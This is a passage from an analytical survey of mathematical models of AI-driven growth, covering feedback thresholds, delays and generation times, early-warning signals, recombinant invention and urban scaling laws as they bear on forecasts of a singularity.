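He then calculates the spectral radius, which is the average factor by which the matrix multiplies gains per cycle over many cycles. Here it is the square root of (φ_S φ_H)/(β_S β_H), which is above 1 exactly when the economists' condition holds. The explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues is also equivalent to a spectral radius above 1. In their model, better software and better hardware both add to the AI labour that does research of either kind, so both entries in the software row are f_S/β_S and both in the hardware row are f_H/β_H. The spectral radius of this matrix is f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H. With both kinds of research fully automated, it is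 1 + 5 = 6, the same total as in the economic model.

Complexity research therefore did not contribute the threshold. Anything new in Burtsev's model must come from the delay, from changes in χ and σ over time, or from a network whose members change how they interact.

### What a delay changes

A delay leaves the threshold at R = 1 but changes the growth above it. With constant g and σ, Burtsev's delayed equation is the same as one that Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed a month later in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They prove that any fixed delay, however short, rules out a finite-time singularity. If the delay is three months, the boost to research during the first three months comes from capability that already existed at the start, so the boost is finite and A stays finite. The boost during the next three months comes from capability in the first three, so A stays finite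 then too, and the same holds for each later period. Any date is a finite number of these periods away, so A is finite on every date.

Burtsev uses the same delay to derive a limit on growth. However much research a company does, a lead in x cannot grow faster than ln R/τ. At R = 1.5 and τ = 0.5 years, the limit is 0.81 a year, which multiplies the lead by 1.5 in each half-year cycle, or by 2.25 over a year. More researchers can bring growth closer to the limit, but only a higher R or a shorter cycle can raise it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026) describes another constraint, the difficulty of dividing research among many workers in parallel, which could take effect before this limit does.

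The limit applies to the logarithm of A, so it still allows very rapid growth. Li and colleagues prove that ln A itself eventually grows at the rate ln R/τ. At a rate of 0.81 a year, a tenfold improvement would become a 180-fold improvement after one year and a 115,000-fold improvement after two.

The delay also matters long before A could become infinite. For illustration, Li and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and start with growth equivalent to a doubling every four and a half months. Without a delay, A becomes infinite after 16.7 months. Solving the same equation with a three-month delay, and with capability flat before the start, gives only about a tenfold improvement by then. A forecaster who left out the delay would overestimate A by an enormous factor within a year and a half, even with the right value of R.

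### Ord on generation time

Toby Ord of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reaches the same conclusion by a more general route. He first asks which equations produce a singularity. If dA/dt = f(A), the waiting times for all the small gains in A add up to the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. A singularity occurs if this total is finite and f(A) stays positive. Ord calls the first requirement the blow-up condition.

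In the usual equation, where f(A) is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential meets this condition. Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A. The growth rate, log A, keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the waiting times add up to infinity, so A is finite on every date. Starting at 2, A reaches about 6.6 at time 1, 168 at time 2 and 1.1 million at time 3. This equation could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. Ord later found that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had already preferred this form because he thought a finite world could hardly produce infinite knowledge.

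Ord admits that this case is narrow, since replacing A log A with A(log A)^1.1 restores the singularity. It becomes much broader once each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions. Let A_n be capability after n trips. If each trip adds A² and capability starts at 2, it grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², capability becomes infinite at a finite date. The sequence never does if every trip takes the same time, because a finite period contains only finitely many trips and each adds a finite amount.

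A singularity therefore requires infinitely many trips in a finite time, so the generation time must approach zero quickly enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose that AI does all the research needed to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

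Ord proves that a singularity occurs if the generation times add up to a finite total and A grows without limit as the number of trips rises. Neither condition can make up for the other. If the nth trip takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A, growth is extremely fast, but there is no singularity, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on adds up to infinity. There is a singularity if the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, because the times add up to a finite total and A still grows without limit.

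Real loops cannot become infinitely short. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for a better way of training models, to seconds for a change to the software that surrounds a model. Li and colleagues caution that their proof does not cover a system with an extra, instantaneous feedback channel, so the very short loops might seem to be an exception. Ord argues that these loops cover only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research, and would soon run out of improvements if the rest stayed the same. No theorem supports this engineering judgement, but it seems reasonable.

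Ord expects growth to accelerate while the generation time is falling, then to continue exponentially at a faster rate once the generation time reaches its minimum. Suppose that each trip around the feedback loop makes AI 10% better and takes 10% less time than the last, starting at six months. Without a minimum, a singularity would arrive after five years. If no trip can take less than a week, the acceleration ends after about 31 trips, a little over two months before the singularity would have arrived. From then on, AI improves by 10% a week, or about 140-fold a year, compared with about 21% a year at the start. Ord stresses that avoiding a singularity would not guarantee safety, and that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year.

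Few people expected a literal infinity, so the main benefit is a new quantity to measure. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the two main stages of training. Doubling times can't replace these reports, because they can shrink towards zero when the gain per trip around the loop rises, even if each trip takes as long as before. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* adds that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next, and that checking each new system may take more effort. Generation times could therefore lengthen as AI improves, and a forecast that assumes they will keep shrinking needs evidence for that assumption.

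### Laboratories that learn from one another

In Burtsev's network model, each company has its own reproduction number and also receives part of what the others discover. The network amplifies gains if the spectral radius of the matrix describing these effects is above 1, which can happen even if every company's own reproduction number is below 1. He calls this threshold collective criticality.

Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each gain in one produces a further gain half as large in the other. If laboratory A makes a discovery worth 1 unit, the next cycle brings 0.7 units to A and 0.5 to B, for a total of 1.2. In the following cycle, A gains 0.74 (0.7 × 0.7 from its own work and 0.5 × 0.5 from B's) and B gains 0.70, for a total of 1.44. The joint reproduction number is 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2. If the laboratories shared nothing, the same discovery would bring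 0.7 units, then 0.49, and the gains would keep shrinking toward zero.

Transfers raise the joint number only if they run both ways. If B learns from A but keeps its own work secret, no gain returns to A, and the joint number stays at 0.7. For two laboratories that are each at 0.7, the joint number is 0.7 plus the square root of the product of the two transfers. Transfers of 0.5 and 0.1 give 0.92, so one secretive laboratory can keep the pair below the threshold.

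Burtsev compares three imaginary networks of three companies or blocs, all starting from the weak case:

| Network | Research effort | Delay (years) | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 4.5 |

In the closed network, the leading laboratory is exactly at 1 on its own, and little transfers between companies. Each member of the open network is below 1, but strong sharing lets the network move from AGI to superintelligence fastest and with the least research effort. The global competition network reaches AGI first because it has the most research effort. Burtsev chose the transfer strengths that produce this ranking, so it is not evidence that openness speeds up takeoff in reality. It does show that the network that reaches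 AGI first need not have the fastest takeoff afterwards.

An aggregate model can still account for much of this. An economist who estimated R from data on the whole AI industry would get 1.2 for the two laboratories, because their combined progress already includes what they learn from each other. A network model would give a different result in two situations. First, an estimate made inside one laboratory would be only 0.7 if it missed the gains that come back through the other, which would make the loop seem further from the threshold than it is. Second, if both laboratories stopped publishing, the joint R would drop from 1.2 to 0.7, but a forecaster who had fitted a constant R to past industry data would keep predicting acceleration. Both claims can be tested in principle, but someone would first have to measure the transfers between laboratories.

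### Looking for warning signs near the threshold

Even if nobody can measure R directly, it might be possible to detect that it is approaching 1. The ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues made the case for such early warnings in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Nature, 2009). The usual approach relies on critical slowing down, in which a stable system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears a tipping point. The effects of disturbances then accumulate, so fluctuations grow and each measurement more closely resembles the one before. Statisticians measure this resemblance as the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is 0 if successive values are unrelated and close to 1 if a deviation persists almost unchanged.

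In AI research, a disturbance might be a lucky discovery that puts a company ahead of its own trend. Below the threshold, the lead fades at a yearly rate of roughly vσ(1−R), where v is the speed at which x is rising. If vσ is 1 per year, the lead halves in 1.4 years at R = 0.5, in 7 years at R = 0.9 and in 14 years at R = 0.95. Someone watching for the threshold would look for leads that last longer and longer.

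Five years of quarterly measurements would hardly be enough to distinguish R = 0.5 from R = 0.9. The autocorrelation would be 0.88 in the first case and 0.98 in the second, and the usual standard error for 20 measurements is about 0.1, as large as the difference. This calculation assumes perfect measurements and a constant R throughout. AI benchmarks are noisy, and developers replace them as models approach the top score, so a real series would be harder to interpret. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists short series, infrequent sampling and measurement error among the main limits of the method even in ecology.

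The system also has to approach the threshold slowly. *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) notes that a fast approach can leave too little time for slowing down to be detected. In Burtsev's weak case, a lead at the starting point would take about 34 years to shrink by half, but R passes 1 in under three years, before anyone would have seen a recovery.

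*Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) explains that the standard theory assumes the system starts in a steady state, the slowing appears in the quantity being measured, and the shift comes from a loss of stability rather than a random shock. AI capability has never been in a steady state, so an analyst must first subtract a trend, and the choice of trend can create or remove the signal. A benchmark score may also miss the relevant quantity, which is how much each improvement helps to produce the next.

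Early warning signals have a mixed record in other fields. The 2012 guide *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* cited some successes but noted that opinions on their practical use differed widely. The review *Early warning signals of infectious disease transitions* reports that the first validation on real outbreak data was encouraging. Epidemics are the closest parallel to AI because they also have a reproduction number. However, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found that the slowing gave beekeepers no usable warning of colony collapse.

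Early warning signals can give false alarms and can also miss real transitions. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* describes both errors, and *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that data can appear to show slowing down when no tipping point is near. Missed transitions are more dangerous for AI policy. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that signals can disappear in systems with many interacting variables, and warns against treating their absence as evidence that a transition is far off. A government that saw no slowing down in AI data would therefore learn almost nothing about R.

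A different test looks for acceleration itself instead of slow recovery. Li and colleagues imagine an ideal observer who sees every improvement when it happens, knows the starting pace and must decide whether growth is steadily exponential or accelerating at one specified rate. They ask how long this observer must watch to be wrong at most 5% of the time, using the same illustrative λ and β as before and no delay. If each improvement makes AI 1% better, the observer needs 130 of them, which take 6.6 months, and an average of 10 months remain before the singularity. If each improvement doubles capability, the observer needs only nine, but these take 17 months and leave an average of less than two months. Progress that comes in a few large jumps gives much less warning than steady progress at a similar pace. Real observers know neither the starting pace nor the rate of acceleration, so they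 would need longer.

Uncertainty about R makes dates even less reliable. Li and colleagues use a range of plausible values with a 74% chance that R is above 1. If it is, the median wait for the singularity is 17 months, but there is a 7% chance of waiting more than ten years. The average wait is infinite because values of R barely above 1 produce extremely long waits. A forecaster in this position can give a median but should not give an expected date.

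No published study appears to have looked for critical slowing down in data on AI capability. The nearest attempt, *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), looks in counts of research papers for a pattern that precedes surges of interest in a topic. It sensibly sets its thresholds on early data and tests them on later years. But it classes a topic as exploding if its annual paper count at least triples from 2022, so a rise from three papers to nine is enough. It also measures research interest rather than AI capability, and presents the pattern as a screening tool, not a forecast.

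Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, propose that companies use their own records to estimate the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to capability. A value above 1 would signal a possible runaway. They state that the result does not depend on the scale used for capability, but this is wrong, because adding a constant to the scores changes the elasticity. Exponential growth has an elasticity of exactly 1, but if 9 is added to every score, the same growth has an elasticity of 10 at the point where the original score was 1. Ord's blow-up condition raises a further problem, because whether a singularity occurs depends on f(A) at every capability level that AI has yet to reach. He accepts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, but argues that no measurement over a limited range can confirm one or rule it out.

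Burtsev recommends measuring the parts of the feedback loop separately: how much research speeds up when AI improves, what share of the gain reaches the next model, how long a cycle takes and how fast research is getting harder. This is similar to contact tracing, where investigators follow individual infections instead of waiting for the trend in total cases to change. AI companies hold most of the necessary records.

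## Models of invention as recombination

Jones's β and Burtsev's hardening rate describe how quickly research gets harder, but not why. Another group of models starts from how people invent things. Brian Arthur, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the economist Martin Weitzman all hold that new technologies are combinations of old ones. An aeroplane combines a glider with an internal combustion engine. Thomas Edison's lighting network combined his electric lamp with the kind of distribution system that gas companies already used. If every invention can be used in further inventions, research might get easier as technology advances. The models differ in what, if anything, prevents this.

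### The adjacent possible

Kauffman calls everything that people could make next from what already exists the adjacent possible. Exploring it also enlarges it, as *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) emphasises, because each new thing can become part of others. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study an equation that counts the combinations (TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible). If M distinct items exist now, the number one step later is:

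M_next = (1−μ)M + α_2 C(M,2) + α_3 C(M,3) + … + α_M C(M,M)

The extinction rate μ is the share of items that disappear in each step, as horse-drawn carriages did after the car arrived. C(M,2) is the number of pairs that M items can form, C(M,3) is the number of trios, and so on up to the single combination of all M. Each α is the share of combinations of a given size that yield a new item in one step. The α values usually fall as the combinations get larger, because joining many things is harder than joining two.

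Ten items can form 45 pairs, 120 trios and 1,013 combinations in total. An eleventh item raises the total to 2,036, because it can join any combination already possible. This doubling explains both the long calm and the explosion. Suppose that M starts at 2, every α is 0.01 and nothing disappears. Only one combination exists at first, so M rises by 0.01 per step (M is an average, so it can be a fraction). M takes about 52 steps to get from 2 to 3 but, under the same rule, only 33 more to pass ten billion.

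The timing of the explosion depends heavily on α. Lowering α to 0.0001 delays it from step 85 to step 7,800. The extinction rate matters less, except near a critical value, 0.5% per step in this example, above which the items eventually die out. At 0.4%, the explosion comes at step 167.

Inventors can also improve a single item without combining it with others. In one version of the equation, each item has a 1% chance per step of producing a new one, and each combination has a one-in-a-million chance. M then grows almost exponentially, at about 1% a step, until it reaches about 17 near step 210 and explodes. In this model, a steady exponential trend is no evidence against a later takeoff.

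Cortês and colleagues conclude that the date is essentially impossible to predict before the explosion is under way. That is true for someone who sees only the curve, but someone who knew the two rates could calculate the date, as they do themselves. Forecasting is difficult mainly because nobody knows the actual rates. Chance adds little uncertainty. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analysed a version in which new items appear at random. In their example, the average time to the explosion is about 242 units, with a standard deviation of 12.

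The simplest version allows only pairs. M items form about M²/2 pairs, so without extinction the equation becomes dM/dt = (α/2)M², which is the basic takeoff equation with r = 2. If α is 0.01 and M starts at 10, the solution is M = 10/(1 − t/20), which is infinite at t = 20. The result changes if new items appear only once per unit of time, so that each step adds 0.005M²:

| Time | Continuous growth | Growth in steps |
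|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 19 |
| 15 | 40 | 33 |
| 19 | 200 | 71 |
| 20 | infinite | 96 |
| 25 | no solution | 21,000 |
| 27 | no solution | 24 billion |

M stays finite at every step, for the same reason that a minimum generation time rules out a singularity in Ord's analysis, but the explosion still happens a few steps later.

*A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) uses M as the level of technology in an ordinary model of output, so it can be compared with Jones's equation. With a fixed number of researchers, r = 2 corresponds to a β of −1, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Davidson and his co-authors used estimates of β ranging from 0.2 to 3.1. Free recombination of pairs therefore conflicts with the measured history of research, and something must be limiting it.

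### Testing as the limit

Weitzman had proposed an answer two decades earlier. In his model, as *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes it, researchers pair two existing ideas, spend money on developing the pair and sometimes get a new idea. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) argued that growth is ultimately limited less by the supply of new ideas than by our ability to "process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Possible combinations multiply so quickly that researchers can soon test only a small fraction of them, and growth then depends on how fast they can test.

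In the pairs-only example, suppose researchers can test at most 200 pairs per unit of time and 1% of tests succeed. They reach this limit at t = 10, when M is 20. After that they find two new items per unit of time, so M is 40 at t = 20 instead of infinite. If testing capacity instead grows in proportion to M from t = 10, M grows exponentially and reaches about 54 by t = 20. Hyperbolic growth continues only if testing capacity grows faster than M.

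Weitzman's argument makes the question an economic one again, because testing costs money. Tsur and Zemel's *Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (2006) extended Weitzman's model to include decisions about research spending. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version of their own equation in which the number of inventors limits how many inventions people can generate and test, but leave it for future work.

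Even unlimited testing need not produce an explosion, because most combinations may be poor. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) treats each combination as a random draw from a distribution in which very good results are extremely rare. If quality follows an exponential distribution, for example, the best of the roughly one million combinations of twenty ingredients is about 14 times as good as the average. Forty ingredients form about a trillion combinations, a million times as many, but the best is only about 28 times as good as the average, or twice as good as the best from twenty ingredients. The number of possible inventions can therefore explode while what they achieve improves steadily.

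### When AI makes some tests cheap

AI could relax Weitzman's limit more in some fields than in others. In the lecture *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, Oettl (2026) divides research into choosing a question, finding an idea, producing a design and testing it. AI is currently best at design, where it can search a huge number of designs for the one that scores highest on a clear measure. In software, testing is also digital, so AI can repeat the whole sequence thousands of times. A new drug still needs clinical trials that take more than ten years and cost about $2 billion, and a new chip still has to be made in a factory.

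Oettl multiplies the productivity of the four stages together, so if AI makes design ten times as productive, the product rises tenfold, however slow testing is. This is inconsistent with Oettl's claim that a bottleneck at any one stage constrains the whole. A bottleneck requires stages that cannot replace one another, as in economists' weak-link models. For example, if designing a drug takes three years and testing it takes ten, instant design shortens the process only from 13 years to ten. AI might also choose better candidates, so that fewer trials fail, but this would not make each trial faster.

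Faster testing in one field would speed up combinations within that field most. For example, 100 software technologies and 100 physical ones form 4,950 software pairs, 4,950 physical pairs and 10,000 mixed pairs. If only software can be tested quickly, researchers can quickly explore about a quarter of these pairs. If this raises the number of software technologies to 1,000, they form almost 500,000 pairs, so software can keep advancing without the other fields. The number of mixed pairs, which still need slow physical tests, grows to 100,000. AI capability could therefore take off while a growing backlog of possible drugs, machines and materials waits for trials.

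AI research itself is a less clear example of a field where testing takes few resources. Its tests are digital, but some may require large training runs, in which case Weitzman's limit would be the familiar shortage of compute for experiments.

### AI as a search through combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, built a model in which AI helps researchers find the few useful combinations among the many useless ones. If the world's stock of knowledge is A, each researcher has access to A^φ ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. The share of all knowledge that one person can use therefore falls as knowledge grows. These ideas form Z = 2^(A^φ) possible combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to:

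(Z^θ − 1)/θ

The parameter θ measures how well researchers can search. When Z is large, a 1% increase in the number of combinations produces about θ percent more discoveries. As θ approaches 0, the expression becomes the logarithm of Z, and the model turns into Jones's research equation, with φ equal to 1−β. A small increase in θ has a large effect:

| Ideas a researcher can use | Discoveries at θ = 0 | Discoveries at θ = 0.1 |
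|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 14 | 30 |
| 40 | 28 | 150 |
| 80 | 55 | 2,550 |

An AI tool that finds relevant papers raises φ, which raises the long-run growth rate. A tool that predicts which molecules will work raises θ. Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ eventually returns to zero, because the growing number of combinations overwhelms any search technology. Under that assumption, AI speeds up growth only temporarily. If θ instead stays at any positive value, however small, the growth rate eventually rises without bound, and the equation meets Ord's condition for a singularity.

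The difference between a temporary boost and a takeoff thus depends on one assumption, for which the model provides no evidence. Agrawal and colleagues say the assumption is appealing partly because it avoids unbounded growth, which would break any reasonable growth model. That is a good reason to doubt that θ stays positive forever, but it does not show how long AI could keep it positive.

Automation may also change which combinations researchers try. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models companies that choose how distant from each other the ideas they combine should be. In the model, combining distant ideas succeeds less often but adds more to knowledge when it does. AI raises the chance of success at every distance, most of all for distant ideas. On its own, this would push companies towards more radical research.

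Competition has the opposite effect, because a successful company earns monopoly profits only until a rival's invention displaces it, and AI makes rivals faster too. Distant combinations also open up more opportunities for those rivals. In the baseline simulation, companies combine increasingly distant ideas until AI performs about 80% of research tasks, then return to nearer ones. Knowledge keeps growing faster because inventions become more frequent. With other parameter values, the distance peaks at about 25% automation, and the growth of knowledge peaks at about 70%.

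If growth did peak at partial automation, that would differ from the aggregate models, in which automating more research always helps. But the percentages depend on the chosen parameters, and the reversal occurs only if rivals gain more from distant combinations. Otherwise, more automation always leads companies to more distant ideas.

Evidence from science is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study of papers from 1980 to 2025 in which natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. They also cite a study of AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. After its release, basic research on proteins with no previously available structure increased relative to research on proteins that already had one. Neither finding tests the model directly, because academic scientists do not usually compete for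 the monopoly profits that drive it.

### Technologies that help one another

A count of combinations treats all items alike, but some technologies help many others and some help none. Jain and Krishna studied this kind of pattern in models of evolving species, where they looked for autocatalytic sets, groups in which every member gets help from at least one other. *Technology networks* (Napolitano, Evangelou and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to technology. In the paper's simplest model, activity in each field grows at a rate equal to the total activity of the fields that help it.

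Suppose field A helps B, B helps C, and all three start with an activity of 1. A stays at 1, B grows linearly and C grows quadratically, so at time 10 their activities are 1, 11 and 61. If C also helps A, the links form a closed cycle and all three fields grow exponentially, each reaching about 22,000 by time 10. One new link can therefore end a long period of slow growth. In AI, the last link might be a model good enough at programming to improve the software that trains its successor.

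Any closed cycle produces exponential growth in this model because nothing damps the activity. If activity faded over time, a cycle would grow only if it also passed a threshold like the one in Burtsev's network of laboratories. A fixed cycle never produces hyperbolic growth, because the growth rate keeps rising only if the links multiply or strengthen.

Napolitano and colleagues looked for such cycles in a database of more than fifty million patent applications. They assigned patents to over 3,000 regions in 39 countries and to 121 technology classes, covering 1980 to 2011. They drew a link from one class to another if regions that specialised in the first tended to specialise in the second a year later. They then compared each link with 1,000 randomly generated datasets for the same pair of years, which preserved, on average, how many classes each region worked in and how many regions worked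 in each class. They kept only the links too strong to be likely by chance, after correcting for the large number of comparisons.

The network contained a single autocatalytic set, which grew over the period. It began almost entirely within chemistry and metallurgy, and by 2010 it covered about half of the network, including every class in the electricity section. Its share of patents rose from about 10% in the early 1980s to almost 80% in the last decade. The average class inside the set had twice as many patents as the average class outside it at the start, and ten times as many by 2011.

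The theory predicts this pattern, but the pattern does not show that the links caused the growth. A region might move from one field to another because a large company or a government paid for both. Growth could also create the links, if fast-growing fields attract regions that already work in related ones. The study compares fields within the same years and does not use early links to predict later patenting, so it is not a hindcast. Its classes are also too broad to reveal feedback within AI research. The same method could be useful inside an AI company, where the nodes might be chip design, training methods, data generation and programming tools. It would have to track whether a gain in one node leads, through others, to further gains in the first.

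### Different parameters, the same past

Koppl and colleagues (2018) argue that recombination made the Industrial Revolution inevitable, without any special cause such as English institutions or religion. They compared their model with two thousand years of world output. *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) adds data on US patents filed between 1835 and 2010. The 2018 model produces a long calm followed by a sudden rise, but so do many others, including the hyperbolic equation that economists use. The model also fits the record with each of the three sets of parameters shown in the 2018 paper, which have 50 or 88 kinds of goods in the year 1 and capital that either wears out at 6% a year or never wears out.

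Parameters that fit the same past can imply very different futures. In the pairs-only example, M follows the same path up to t = 10 under three different assumptions about testing. At t = 20, M is infinite if testing is unlimited, 40 if it is capped, and 54 if it grows in proportion to M after t = 10. A forecaster with data only from before the limit was reached could not have known which to expect.

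Koppl and colleagues chose to explain the past rather than predict the future. They recall a 1960 paper in *Science* by Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors, who fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow around 1970. The curve had fitted centuries of data but did not account for people having fewer children as they grew richer.

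For AI, nobody appears to have measured the share of combinations that succeed, how θ changes as models improve, or how fast testing capacity grows. An AI company could estimate the success rate and the growth in testing capacity from its experiment logs, which would show how many ideas its researchers and AI agents try, how many improve a model, and how much compute each trial uses. The success rate matters as much as the number of trials. If AI let a company try ten times as many ideas but only a tenth as many of them worked, the company would make no more discoveries than before.

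## Scaling laws in cities, populations and neural networks

Researchers who study scaling start from measurements, whereas recombination models start from a theory of how people invent and lack measurements of its main parameters. Scaling researchers record how one quantity changes with another across many cases, summarise the pattern as an exponent, and ask what it implies for growth. Their best-known results concern cities. The physicist Geoffrey West, a former president of the Santa Fe Institute, has used these results to forecast ever faster innovation that ends in a finite-time singularity.

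### How cities scale

A scaling law for cities has the form Y = cN^r, where N is a city's population, Y is a citywide total, such as wages or roads, and c is a constant. If r is 1, Y rises in proportion to population. If r is above 1, larger cities have more Y per person, and if r is below 1, they have less.

Bettencourt, Lobo, West and colleagues estimated r (which they write as β) for more than twenty quantities in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (2007). They used mostly US data, with some from Europe and China. Where they could, they defined a city as a labour market, meaning an urban core plus the surrounding districts from which many people commute to it. They plotted the logarithm of Y against the logarithm of N for all the cities in a country and fitted a straight line, whose slope is r.

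| Quantity | Cities and year | r | Change per person when population doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private research jobs | 266 in the US, 2002 | 1.34 | +27% |
| New patents | 331 in the US, 2001 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Serious crimes | 287 in the US, 2003 | 1.16 | +12% |
| Total wages | 361 in the US, 2002 | 1.12 | +9% |
| Housing | 316 in the US, 1990 | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface | 29 in Germany, 2002 | 0.83 | −11% |
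| Petrol stations | 318 in the US, 2001 | 0.77 | −15% |

Infrastructure has exponents near 0.8 because many people can share a road or a cable. The usual explanation for exponents above 1 is that people produce ideas and income by interacting, and the number of possible pairs of people grows roughly as the square of the population. Walking speed also rises by about 6% with each doubling of a city's population.

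### From an exponent to a singularity

Bettencourt and his co-authors turned these snapshots into an equation for growth. Suppose that a city produces resources of cN^r a year. It spends m a year on the upkeep of each resident and uses the rest to add residents, at a cost of E each. Then cN^r = mN + E(dN/dt), which rearranges to:

dN/dt = (c/E)N^r − (m/E)N

Apart from the upkeep term, this is the basic takeoff equation. If r is below 1, upkeep eventually rises to match production and the population levels off, much as an animal stops growing. If r is 1 and production exceeds upkeep, growth is exponential.

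To see what happens when r is above 1, let u = N^(1−r), which shrinks towards zero as N grows towards infinity. Substituting u into the equation gives:

du/dt = −(r−1)(c − mu)/E

If c is larger than mu at the start, u falls, and it falls faster as it gets smaller, so it reaches zero at a finite date. The condition means that the average resident produces more than his or her own upkeep. If q is the ratio of production to upkeep at the start, the waiting time is:

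t = E/((r−1)m) × ln(q/(q−1))

Suppose adding a resident takes as many resources as maintaining one for 20 years, r is 1.2 and q is 1.5. The city initially grows 2.5% a year and would have an infinite population after 110 years. If q is below 1, the city shrinks instead.

No city can have infinitely many residents, so this growth must stop or change before then. Bettencourt and colleagues argue that resources run short, q drops below 1 and the city collapses, unless a major innovation changes c, m or E and starts a new cycle. They estimate that a city of a million people has at most about 50 years before it needs such an innovation. That estimate corresponds to an r of about 1.1, while the measured exponents for wages, output and invention range from 1.12 to 1.34. With an r of 1.2, the same formula gives six years.

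The time available before the singularity shrinks as the city grows, in proportion to 1/N^(r−1). At r = 1.1, a city ten times as large has 21% less time. If each innovation allowed tenfold growth and the first cycle lasted 50 years, the next two would last about 40 and 32 years, and all the cycles together would total about 240 years. Innovation therefore only postpones the singularity, because the city would need infinitely many innovations within that time. The same kind of sum appears in Solomonoff's example of a computer that keeps doubling its own speed.

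West has drawn the same conclusion in interviews. On the podcast The Great Simplification, he warned that having to do things ever faster "eventually leads to a socioeconomic heart attack". The physicist Sean Carroll, recounting West's argument on his podcast, Preposterous Universe, observed that West hardly mentioned AI and that the cause of the acceleration was almost irrelevant to the argument. On this view, AI would be one more in a series of innovations that have to come faster anyway.

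The direct evidence for shortening cycles is thin. Bettencourt and colleagues plotted the growth rate of New York's population and found that periods of accelerating growth became shorter over time, which fit the formula with r = 1.09. This evidence comes from a single city, and they picked out the periods after the fact.

### Whether the exponents describe a growing city

The singularity requires r to be above 1, so a small error in r can change the forecast completely. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws*, Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues (2013) tested how much r depends on how city boundaries are drawn. They divided England and Wales into cities in more than 20,000 ways by varying the population density that counts as urban, the share of commuters required for a district to count as part of a city, and the minimum size of a city.

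Arcaute and colleagues found that most quantities in British cities rose in proportion to population, wherever they drew the boundaries. These included total income, for which the theory predicts an exponent r above 1. An r of 1 would rule out the singularity. Patents had an exponent above 1 when the researchers counted every city of more than 10,000 people, but with a minimum of 50,000 they could not rule out an exponent of exactly 1. Some of the most inventive places for their size, such as Cambridge, were small. London may also distort the British figures, because it does business with the whole country and the world.

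Other data fit the theory better. In *Analyzing urban scaling laws in the United States over 115 years*, Burghardt, Uhl and colleagues (2024) studied 857 metropolitan areas from 1900 to 2015. The exponents for infrastructure stayed close to the predicted values for a century, though they varied between regions. But these exponents are below 1, so the result does not support the part of the theory that predicts a singularity.

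A deeper problem is that the exponent comes from comparing many cities at one date, while the growth equation describes one city over time. If one city has a million people and covers 200 square kilometres, and another has four million and covers 400, then four times the population goes with twice the area, and r is 0.5. But if each city keeps its own density as it grows, the smaller one will cover 800 square kilometres when it reaches four million people, not the 400 predicted from the comparison.

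Depersin and Barthelemy (2017), in *From global scaling to the dynamics of individual cities*, found this kind of mismatch in traffic delays in 101 US cities between 1982 and 2014. A comparison of the cities in 2014 gives an exponent of 1.23. Only about 30% of the cities followed a power law of their own, with an average exponent of 2.46. In another 40%, the exponent changed abruptly, on average from 5.35 to 1.32. In Birmingham, Alabama, delays per driver and the average distance driven both stopped rising in 1998. Cities that had the same number of drivers and the same delays at one time had different delays later, so a city's history mattered as well as its size.

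The gap is even larger for wages, which are closer to the economic growth in West's argument. *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities* (Marquis and Barthelemy, 2026) reports a wage exponent of 1.13 across 363 US metropolitan areas in 2006, which had been stable for decades. Within individual cities over time, the exponent averaged between 4 and 5.

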